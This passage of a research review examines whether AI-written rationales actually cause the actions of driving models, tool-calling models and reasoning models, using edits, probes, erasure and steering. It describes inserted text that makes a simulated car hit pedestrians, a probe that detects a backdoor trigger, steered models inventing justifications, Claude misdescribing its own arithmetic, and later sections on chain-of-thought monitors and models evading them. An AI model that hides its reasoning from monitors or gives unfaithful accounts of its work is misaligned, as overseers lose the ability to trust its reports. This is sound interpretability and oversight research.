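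This measure is lenient, and a car whose text usually recommends maintaining speed while it cruises will score well on it. The researchers conclude that ORION's text and path respond separately to the same camera images. Any score that compares the text with the path, however strict, can be high because of this common cause, including the consistency scores from the Pinocchio critic.

A low score can also mislead. Suppose a car travelling at 6 metres per second would speed up to 7.2 without any text, but speeds up only to 6.8 when its text recommends slowing down. The text changed the car's speed in the recommended direction, but this counts as a mismatch because the car still accelerated. Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower than ORION on the match between text and motion, yet its path did respond to the meaning of inserted text.

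### Text that steers a car towards a pedestrian

Alpamayo writes a single sentence before it plans a path, so the researchers inserted single sentences. One was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear. Two others were instructions to stop, one for a pedestrian and one for a stationary car in the lane. In both versions of the model, the instruction to accelerate lengthened the path and the instructions to stop shortened it. The changes were only 4 to 7 centimetres at two seconds for the older version, R1, and larger for version 1.5.

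Each of these sentences contains both an announcement ("stop" or "accelerate") and a reason, and the path could have followed the announcement alone. To separate the two, an experimenter could keep the word "stop" and change the reason from a blocked lane to a clear one, or keep the mention of the pedestrian and drop the word "stop". An engineer who wants to know whether the car slowed *for the pedestrian* needs this kind of test.

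In another set of trials, the researchers put a real obstacle in the simulated road and inserted the instruction to accelerate. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With the inserted text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane, the inserted text had no effect.

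The researchers infer that text can override the camera input when an obstacle is hard to see but not when it dominates the view. With so few trials, the difference between the two pedestrian positions is weak evidence for this, but the contrast with the stopped car is clearer. The new sentence also replaced the one the model had written about the obstacle. Inserting a neutral sentence about the weather instead would show whether the car hit the pedestrian because an instruction to accelerate was added or because the instruction to stop was removed.

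Testing in CARLA probably exaggerates these effects. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on its own recordings of real roads, but the researchers tested it on CARLA's artificial images because of licensing restrictions. A model that has trouble interpreting the images may rely more on its text. The researchers therefore treat the sizes of the effects as upper limits, though they expect the direction to be the same on real roads. ORION trained on data from CARLA, so differences between the two models may partly reflect ORION's familiarity with the simulator.

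Training may explain why version 1.5 responds more than R1. *Alpamayo-R1* describes reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the reasoning and the action, and reports that it improved this agreement by 37%. The researchers who ran the simulator tests believe version 1.5 had this training and the R1 model they used didn't. A model can get this reward by learning to write text that fits the path it was already going to take, or by learning to follow its text. Only learning to follow the text would make the path respond to a sentence somebody else wrote.

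A strong content effect isn't always desirable. When ORION's text mentioned a nearby red light, it gave the correct colour only 54% of the time. These errors did no direct harm because the meaning of the text doesn't affect ORION's driving. The same errors in Alpamayo 1.5 could send the car through the light.

### Subtracting the effect of rewording

In experiments on AutoVLA, Manalu and colleagues found that the rationale predicted the car's direction but barely influenced it. They also tested ORION and both versions of Alpamayo on recordings of real roads, including 349 driving events in the format NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo.

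They measured how far each edit moved the path, averaged over all of its points, and subtracted the distance that a harmless paraphrase moved it:

content effect = distance moved by the edit − distance moved by a paraphrase

If negating the decision moves the path by 90 centimetres and rewording it moves the path by 30, the effect of meaning is the difference, 60 centimetres. The subtraction removes the disturbance that any new wording would cause. It would show that meaning does not steer the hospital robot that counts characters, because a rewording can turn that robot around as easily as a change of meaning can.

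Manalu and colleagues replaced the decision with one from another scene, rewrote it, or negated it. They also deleted the text or replaced it with filler, to test whether the model only needed some text to be there. For comparison, they blanked the camera images. The table gives the results in centimetres, with the paraphrase's effect subtracted from the first five columns.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
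|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 45 | 39 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 237 |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 67 | 44 | 11 | 26 | 4 | 258 |
| ORION | 18 | 19 | 2 | −2 | 11 | 241 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 22 | 3 | 7 | 48 | 10 | 324 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 48 | 64 | 60 | 328 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded mostly to whether normal text was present. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths, on average, 15.65% as far as blanking the cameras did, compared with 3.26% for edits to the decision. Rewriting ORION's decision to recommend the opposite direction had no more effect than a paraphrase. This agrees with the simulator tests, which used different roads, different edits and a different measure, so the finding about ORION is fairly secure.

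Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. All three edits to the decision moved its path by around half a metre or more, but deleting the text moved it barely more than a paraphrase did. The camera input can probably make up for missing text, as a backup cause would, but text with the wrong decision still shifts the path. An experimenter who had only deleted the text would have concluded that Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't use it.

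The measure records how far the path moved but not in which direction. If a car's text changed from "left" to "right" and its path moved further left, the result would still count as a content effect. The table can therefore show only that the path was sensitive to the change. The simulator tests on Alpamayo recorded whether the path became longer or shorter, so they can show that the car did what the text recommended.

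Manalu and colleagues tested direction separately, without editing anything. In scenes where the text said the car would go left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes on the second dataset, much as it had on the first. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and R1 in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

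Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction thus does not predict its path, even though editing the decision in its text changes the path more than for any other model in the table. AutoVLA shows the opposite pattern, with a stated direction that predicts its path better and edits that change the path less. Two independent teams, using different measures, have now found models whose text predicts the motion better than other models' text does but affects it less.

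The figures for Alpamayo may partly reflect how "left" and "right" are used in its rationales. In some of them, the word describes a nudge to one side of the lane to clear an obstacle. Over six seconds, a gentle bend in the road can carry the car much further sideways than a nudge does, so a path that shifts left within its lane may still end on the right. In Alpamayo 1.5, the median paths for "left" and "right" ended only 1 centimetre apart. They ended 7 metres apart for AutoVLA on the first dataset, where many of the stated directions may have been full turns.

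Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. Manalu and colleagues edited images to remove an object that a model had mentioned, then ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had recommended a nudge to the right because a stopped truck was blocking part of the lane. Without the truck, it recommended a nudge to the left because a vehicle was entering from the right. Its path stayed approximately the same, although the path can also respond to changes in the images.

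### Strong or weak?

The simulator researchers call Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak in all the models they tested, but their measurements differ much less than their conclusions.

The findings differ partly because the studies compare the effect with different things. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 64 centimetres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. Manalu and colleagues call this weak because it is only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras removes nearly everything the car needs, so one would expect its path to change drastically. A 2-metre change at the end of a path can determine whether a car passes a cyclist or hits one. The simulator researchers compared the path with the one the model would have taken under its own text, and by that standard a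 pedestrian collision is a large effect.

The scenes also differed. The main simulator tests took place on empty roads, where the car had no visible reason to stop and little in view contradicted an instruction to accelerate. The simulator images were also unlike those in the model's training. Manalu and colleagues used real traffic and familiar images, so the cameras provided more useful information to weigh against the text. The simulator researchers predicted that the text would have less effect under these conditions.

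The tests may also have concerned different parts of driving. The simulator researchers inserted sentences about speed and measured speed, while the test in which Alpamayo 1.5 did no better than chance was about left and right. Its text could influence how fast it drives while the images determine where it steers. The 2-metre movement of the endpoint is compatible with this, because the endpoint moves whether the path stops short or swerves. The distances alone don't show which happened. Manalu and colleagues could find out by splitting each distance into a forward part and a sideways part and checking each against the text.

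### Models trained with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) made an earlier and broader claim in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposing that the reasoning of driving models is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the planned path. Their main evidence came from training the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL, on different versions of a dataset and comparing how well the resulting models drove.

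A model trained on camera images, reasoning, and a text description of the car's speed, recent path and route scored 92.4 out of 100 on simulated drives. A model trained without the reasoning scored 92.6, and one trained without the reasoning or the images scored 92.5. Removing only the text description lowered the score to 79.2.

Manalu and colleagues object that this compares separately trained models. A cashier who learns the job without a calculator may become as fast as one who learns with it, but the second cashier's calculator may still affect the totals. Likewise, a model that trains without reasoning may find another way to plan a path. Its score shows that reasoning isn't necessary for driving well on this test, but not how a model with reasoning uses it. The test also seems rather easy, since a model could do well without seeing the road, apparently by continuing what the car was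 already doing.

Song and colleagues also report results from a single trained model, which avoid the objection. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so a leftward drift became a rightward one, and kept the images unchanged. On a left-hand curve, the model still wrote that it should steer left, but the end of its planned path moved from 3.6 metres on the left to 1.4 metres on the right. They found the same contradiction between reasoning and path in every case they inspected.

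This shows that the description of the car's motion can outweigh the text. But the edit changed the car's history and not the reasoning, so it doesn't rule out that the text has some influence. Without the text, the path might have ended even further to the right.

Song and colleagues also measured the model's attention to earlier tokens. In the last layer, 27% of the attention from the planned path went to the description of the car's motion, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. They take this as further evidence that planning depends on the description. However, 19% is not negligible, and attention to a token doesn't show how the model used that token. A model could attend to its reasoning but use only the length of the text, as ORION appears to do.

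### Five contradictory rationales

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, edited the reasoning itself, but in only one scene, where a car was accelerating straight through a green light. They replaced the car's rationale with five others in turn: a pedestrian is approaching, so be cautious; the light has turned red, so brake at once; accelerate; turn left; turn right. If the meaning of the text affects the path, these five rationales should produce clearly different paths.

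They ran the test on Alpamayo 1.5, another driving model called OpenREAD, and two general models that process images and text. With the images available, all four models produced nearly identical paths whichever rationale they had. Chembu and colleagues then hid some of the inputs:

| What the model had besides the rationale | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and the car's recent motion | No effect | No effect |
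| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Recent motion only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

When the images were hidden, the two general models produced paths that made no sense, so their results say little about the rationale.

OpenREAD's text can evidently steer the car, but only when there are no images to outweigh it. DeepThinkVLA showed something similar when correct reasoning led the robot to act correctly despite a wrong instruction.

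The result for Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts the other two teams' results, which showed that changing the same model's text moved its path. One scene can't settle the disagreement. The text may have unusually little influence when the road is clear and the light is green, as it did when the car was stopped in the simulator. But this doesn't explain why the text had no effect even when the model had no other information.

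Other results from Chembu and colleagues also make it doubtful that Alpamayo 1.5 ignores text altogether. In a larger test, they described a change to the scene in words, such as a light turning red, and asked each model to plan a path for the changed scene. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, which fits the other evidence that it ignores meaning. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in only 34%, and in 16.8% it changed clearly in the right way. These descriptions were part of the question, not the model's rationale. Some questions also asked for a path over a different time span, so some of the changes may not have come from the meaning of the descriptions.

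Another possibility is that the five rationales never reached the part of Alpamayo that plans the path. Putting the model's own text back wouldn't reveal this fault, because the path stays the same whether the insertion works or does nothing. An experimenter can check by inserting a text that has already changed the path, such as the sentence that sent the simulated car into the pedestrian.

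## Information that can be read inside a model but may not be used

Activity inside a model, like a rationale, can carry information about an action without helping to produce it. Suppose an engineer opens the hospital robot and finds a wire whose voltage always shows which way the robot will turn. The wire may drive the wheels, or it may only light a lamp on the robot's back. The engineer might find out which by cutting the wire, but not by measuring its voltage more carefully.

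### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from one of a transformer's internal states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe on labelled states, without changing the model, and then test it on new states.

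If the probe is accurate, the state contains information about the property. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that often accompanies the property. For example, common words are more likely to be certain parts of speech, so a probe for parts of speech might be measuring how common a word is. A complicated probe can also find patterns in noise.

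To check whether a probe has learned the labels itself rather than read them from the model, researchers give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe on those. If this kind of probe gets 90% of the real labels right and 85% of the random ones, its success is weak evidence about the model. Even a probe that does much better on the real labels shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

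For some purposes, it is enough that information can be read inside a model, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. A simple probe separated prompts with the trigger from normal ones almost perfectly. Such a probe can warn of misbehaviour whether it detects a cause of the misbehaviour or a side effect of the trigger.

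### Erasing the property

To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased it from the internal state and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. If a probe reads the property using the weights w, one step of erasure is

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and a probe that reads only the first number can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still detect it from another combination of the numbers, so the researchers keep training probes and erasing the directions they use until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

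Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text around them. Any damage to BERT's internal state might worsen its predictions, so they removed an equal number of random directions as a control.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words predicted correctly | After erasing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
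| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe detected the starts of phrases fairly accurately, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information nearly destroyed them. Across the six properties in the experiment, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

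The result for phrases doesn't prove that BERT ignores them. Elazar and colleagues erased the information at the end of the network and suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The input in these runs also included the word BERT had to predict, which made the task easy. When they hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold the same information in a second form or reach the same output by another route. Erasure, like editing a rationale, can therefore miss a cause that has a backup.

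Erasure can also remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. To erase the detailed part of speech, the original method removed 765 directions from states with only 768 dimensions. In two of the three tests, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property, so the drop in accuracy in those tests was no longer evidence that BERT used the property.

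Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which is the difference between the average state for that label and the average state for all the others. LEACE is proven to remove everything a simple weighted-sum probe could read. With mean projection, erasing the detailed part of speech took 45 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while random removal left it at 93.9%. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 71.0%. So BERT does seem to use the detailed part of speech, but much less than the original drop to 12.3% suggested. They had no data for the phrase tests, so they couldn't check that result with the better methods.

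### Decisions that are readable before the reasoning

Probes can also read a model's eventual decision before it writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied tool calls, in which a model uses an outside program to do something such as look up the weather. Each prompt contained a user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model wrote a chain of thought, then either called a tool or replied without one.

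Probes trained on a model's internal state just before the first word of reasoning could distinguish cases with a tool call from cases without one. Across two models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B) and two sets of prompts (When2Call and BFCL), the probes scored above 90% in all four combinations and above 95% in three. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 50%.

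The decision became harder to read about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but by the end it was almost perfectly readable. Probe readings at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the first probe, but in others the decision may have changed during the reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar test on yes-or-no questions with five small Gemma and Qwen models. The same kind of score, which runs from 0 to 1, was at least 0.99 for questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone, and for questions about acceptable behaviour. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, raising one Gemma model from 65% to 90%. The models apparently worked out many of those answers in the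 written reasoning.

A probe can predict a model's action by detecting information about the prompt, which often largely settles the answer. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has already decided. Some prompts in When2Call, for example, list no tools. A probe that detected the empty list would predict "no tool call" very well, but a person could make the same prediction from the prompt alone. To find out whether the readable signal affects the decision, an experimenter has to change the signal and check whether the decision changes.

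### Steering the signal

Steering is a way to do this. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the early internal states that preceded tool calls, subtracted the average of those that didn't, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's states as it ran:

h′ = h + αv, where v = (average before tool calls) − (average before other replies)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision, with 100 test cases in each cell.

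| Model | Prompts | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a control direction, taken from an unrelated task about true and false statements, reversed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

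Steering also changed the reasoning. In one case a user typed "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it had no way to play music and said so. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available tool was the volume control, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". On When2Call, steering made Qwen3-4B start calling a tool in 62 cases. Two language models classified the reasoning in these cases and agreed on 58. In 53 of those, the steered model invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in the other 5 it noticed an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

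Cox and colleagues found similar inventions. One of their models normally judged it implausible that the footballer Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. When steered, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the free throw plausible.

The control was a random direction of the same size, at right angles to the probe's direction. Unlike the control for tool calls, it reversed a fair number of answers. As the steering grew stronger, the reversal rate tended to level off near 50%, as it would if the model were guessing. The probe's direction reversed more answers than the random one, especially in the two biggest models. The signal therefore has an effect of its own, but some of the reversals probably come from steering disrupting the model's reasoning. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, a judge model classed 108 as both starting from false premises and reaching a conclusion that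 didn't follow from them.

In another test, a probe scored above 0.9 on GPT-OSS 20B's answers about anachronisms, so the signal was readable, but steering it barely changed the answers. GPT-OSS 20B was the only one of the six models trained in lengthy reasoning. It may not use the signal, or the steering method may not suit this model.

### Does the signal act through the text?

A rationale and an action can agree because a common cause produced both. In these experiments, the early signal inside the model is a candidate for that cause, because changing it changes both the reasoning and the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether some of the reasoning is "performative", but they don't quite conclude that the model decides first and that the reasoning which follows has no effect on the decision.

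Being able to predict a model's tool call with a probe before the model writes its reasons doesn't show that the reasons had no effect. A doctor may suspect appendicitis as soon as a patient walks in, and be right nine times in ten. The suspicion leads the doctor to order a scan, and the scan may still determine whether the patient has an operation. In the same way, an early leaning towards a tool call may lead a model to write reasons for the call, and the call may depend on those reasons. A probe would predict the call equally well whether the leaning acted entirely through the text or bypassed it.

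Another experiment by Cox and colleagues shows that the chain of thought can affect the answer even when the answer is readable in advance. For questions the models had answered correctly, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the chain of thought so that it implied the opposite answer. GPT-5 also left out any statement of the answer so the models couldn't copy it. On anachronisms, where the early signal predicted the answer almost perfectly, the altered reasoning changed 52% to 78% of answers, depending on the model. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14%. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can override it.

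In the tool-call experiments, the steered signal may have acted partly through the text. When Qwen3-4B could write its reasoning, steering made it start calling a tool in 62% of the When2Call cases, compared with 29% when it had to respond without reasoning. However, the researchers steered the model at every token, so longer responses also received more steering.

Cox and colleagues point to evidence for the direct route. Steered models sometimes wrote correct premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them. One wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and papayas cost more, then answered that it was implausible that limes are the cheapest. The judge put 40 of the 200 sampled answers in this category. The meaning of the text can't have led to these answers. But Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have pushed the model directly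 towards "yes" or "no". If so, these answers don't show that the *early* signal bypasses the text in normal use.

They suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. A fuller test would separate the signal from the text, much as mediation experiments separate an input from a rationale. For the request to play "Baby Shark", an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Steer only the internal state just before the reasoning, where the probe read the signal, and check that this is enough to make the model call the volume tool.
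2. Save the reasoning from this run and from a normal run, and cut any sentence that announces the decision.
3. Paste each text into a run with steering and a run without it, and record whether the model calls the tool.

| Early signal | Pasted reasoning | If the signal acts only through the text | If it bypasses the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | From the normal run | No call | No call |
| Steered | From the steered run | Call | Call |
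| Normal | From the steered run | Call | No call |
| Steered | From the normal run | No call | Call |

The published steering experiments compare only the first two rows, where the two explanations make the same prediction. Testing the last two rows would distinguish the explanations. If the model called the tool in both of those rows, the signal would be acting by both routes.

### An addition explained by carrying

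In the steering experiments, researchers altered a model's decision, and its reasoning changed to match. A rationale can also misdescribe a computation that nobody has altered. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, including how it added 36 and 59.

Researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths to add the numbers. One estimated the rough size of the sum, arriving at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

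This explanation is correct arithmetic and leads to Claude's answer. It would also do very well on a simulatability test, because someone who believed it would predict Claude's answers to other sums by carrying, and would be right whenever Claude added correctly. The explanation is wrong only about how Claude computed the answer. Claude may have learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, and learned to add in some other way.

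The two accounts make different predictions about interventions. Suppose an experimenter changed the internal estimate from about 92 to about 62 and left the path for the last digit alone. If Claude combines the two paths, it should answer 65. The school method has no rough estimate to change, so it doesn't predict that answer.

The tracing methods capture only part of a model's computation, according to a short news item, *Language model mysteries revealed*, so they could have missed some carrying inside Claude. The finding also concerns an explanation that Claude gave after its answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to get the answer, and the same explanation could then have been accurate.

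### Shared concepts

Another way to compare reasoning with internal computation is to check whether the same concepts are active when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* for five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on four sets of questions.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal state down into a small number of active features from a very long list. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic, such as cultural heritage or academic exams, and Wang and colleagues treat them as concepts. They recorded which features were active as the model gave its answer in each run, and how strongly, then calculated three measures of overlap:

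- *Cosine similarity* compares the overall pattern of strengths and is 1 if the patterns are identical.
- *Jaccard similarity* is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. If three are active in each run and two of them are the same, it is 2/4, or 0.5.
- *Recall* takes the features that were active in the direct run and divides their total strength after reasoning by their total strength in the direct run.

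A fourth measure involves an intervention. Wang and colleagues removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features removed)

For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the three overlap measures were 0.91, 0.61 and 0.86, but Δp was only 0.145. For Qwen3-8B on the same questions, the median cosine similarity was a little lower (0.87 compared with Llama's 0.93), but Δp was 0.64.

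Overlap also poorly predicted which individual answers depended on the shared features. Within each model and set of questions, the average rank correlations between Δp and the overlap measures ranged from −0.02 to 0.22. Of the answers with above-average cosine similarity, 54% also had an above-average Δp, compared with the roughly half expected if overlap were irrelevant.

For Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, removing features active in only one of the runs lowered the answer's probability by about 0.16, compared with 0.64 for an equal number of shared features. But removing an equal number of the strongest features lowered it by 0.68. The shared features may therefore matter because they are strong rather than because the reasoning also activates them.

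The low figure for Llama also needs careful interpretation. In the run with written reasoning, removing the shared features lowered the probability of its answer by 0.16, while removing every feature that had been active in the direct run lowered it by only 0.20. The shared features thus accounted for most of the effect that this method could detect. Llama may have assigned its answers lower probabilities to begin with, which would limit how far they could fall, or it may have had other ways of producing the answers. Wang and colleagues mention redundancy as a reason why features that overlap closely may have little effect when removed. The weak correlations within each model are better evidence that overlap does not reliably indicate causal effect.

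Δp doesn't test whether the rationale caused the answer, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. The direct run contains no rationale, and in the other run they removed features at the answer without changing the text. They also kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, which excludes the cases where reasoning changed the answer. A high Δp shows that the model relies on certain concepts when it answers directly and that those concepts are also active after it reasons, but the question itself could activate them both times. To connect them to the rationale, an experimenter would have to change the part of the rationale about a concept, check whether the corresponding feature changes at the answer, and then restore the feature's original value to see whether the original answer returns.

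## What an overseer may conclude from a rationale that matches the action

Most overseers can't trace features inside a model. They have a log of rationales and actions, and perhaps a high rate of agreement between the two. It is tempting to reason from that agreement as follows:

1. The rationale reliably predicts the action.
2. Whatever reliably predicts an action reflects its cause.
3. So the rationale tells us why the system took the action.

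Whether a rationale predicts the action has to be measured, and the answer varies across cases. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations helped other models predict their answers to similar questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar test on different tasks, in which the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong.

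When a rationale predicts an action, the claim that it therefore "reflects the cause" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that some causal connection links the rationale to the action. This is usually true, since a coincidence rarely lasts, but it doesn't show that the rationale explains the action. A falling barometer is causally connected to the coming storm and doesn't explain it. The stronger meaning is that the rationale states the cause. A rationale that did so would explain the action, but this doesn't follow from its predicting the action. ORION's text matched its driving better than two other models' text matched theirs, although the meaning of ORION's text had no effect on the path. The argument seems sound only because it is easy to accept the weaker claim and then draw the conclusion from the stronger one.

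### Two invoice checkers

This mistake may do no harm until something changes. Suppose two companies each use an AI system to check invoices. The system writes either "This looks genuine, so I will pay it" or "This looks forged, so I will hold it", then pays or holds the invoice. Each company runs a test on 1,000 invoices, half of them forged. Both systems hold 500, and in both the action matches the text 95% of the time. But they work differently:

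- *Fork.* The text generator examines the letterhead and is right about 95% of invoices. The payment program ignores the text and holds any invoice with a new bank account number. In the test, every forgery has a new number and no genuine invoice does.
- *Chain.* The text generator examines the letterhead and is always right. The payment program reads the text and follows it 95% of the time.

Suppose each company trains its text generator to sound more reassuring, and 40% of the warnings turn into "This looks genuine, so I will pay it". Or suppose the companies don't change their text generators, but a bank merger gives every supplier a new account number.

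| | Fork: text matches action | Fork: invoices held | Chain: text matches action | Chain: invoices held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95% | 500 | 95% | 500 |
| More reassuring text | 77% | 500 | 95% | 320 |
| New account numbers | 50% | 1,000 | 95% | 500 |

With the more reassuring text, the fork still holds every forgery, but its text predicts its actions less accurately. A reader who believes "I will pay it" is now wrong 31% of the time, up from 5%. In the chain, the payments change along with the text, so the system pays 205 forgeries instead of 25, yet the text matches the action as often as before. An overseer who tracked only the match between text and action would investigate the fork and miss the chain.

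The merger, by contrast, affects only the fork. Text and action had agreed there because forgery produced both odd letterheads and new account numbers. Once genuine suppliers have new numbers too, the fork holds their invoices while displaying a rationale for paying them. The chain never used the account numbers, so it behaves as before. If, instead of the merger, forgers learned to copy letterheads perfectly, the chain would pay nearly all of their invoices and the fork would pay none.

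The example assumes that the training changes only the text. In a single neural network, the text and the action depend on many of the same internal states, so training for tone could also change a fork's actions. An overseer couldn't use the match between text and action in the original test to tell whether those actions had changed.

### Predicting and flagging

Statistical dependence between the rationale and the action is enough for predicting behaviour under familiar conditions. For a clerk at the company with the fork, the text is a good guide to which suppliers will ring to complain about late payment, even though the payment program doesn't use it. But the clerk needs to check again that the text and the action match whenever the model, its training or the invoices change. More fluent text doesn't replace that check. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting explanations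 to be more fluent barely improved a judge model's predictions of another model's answers.

An overseer who wants to flag bad outputs needs the rationale to carry information about one property of the action, such as whether it is fraudulent. The limit that Anwar and colleagues proved for such monitors holds however the information got into the text. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition does not require the text to cause anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring chains of thought for signs of an intent to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor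 them may not last.

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so a monitor's record on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to how well it will handle serious ones. An overseer would like a reason to expect the evidence to be in the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed one in 2025, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model that can do a task without written reasoning may produce a chain of thought that just justifies an answer it has already computed. But if the task is too hard for that, they argue, the reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. On this view, earlier failures, such as models not mentioning hints they had used, occurred because the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

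Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that Emmons and colleagues tested whether models could hide their reasoning about a particular topic when the task required them to write it out, and that monitoring was perfect or close to it. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour.

Bürger and colleagues then showed that a model may need its chain of thought and still not mention everything that influenced its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B the records of patients with ten thyroid conditions and asked for a diagnosis. To make sure that the written reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. They then deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared about a thousand chains of thought written with that fact and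 a thousand written without it. The share of right answers that must owe something to the fact is at least

R = (P(right with the fact) − P(right without it)) / P(right with the fact)

If the model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, R is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The actual average R was 19% for sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never used either fact in their reasoning.

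The facts might have bypassed the reasoning and affected only the final answer. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact, cut them off where it had settled on an answer, and added the fact just before the final answer. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, although a reader would not have found it there.

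This result is compatible with that of Emmons and colleagues. A patient's sex can tilt a diagnosis slightly at many points without the rationale ever discussing it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the thing being monitored for takes many consecutive steps to work out, as they think it probably did in the earlier test. Such steps might be needed for a complicated fraud but not for a slight prejudice. Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

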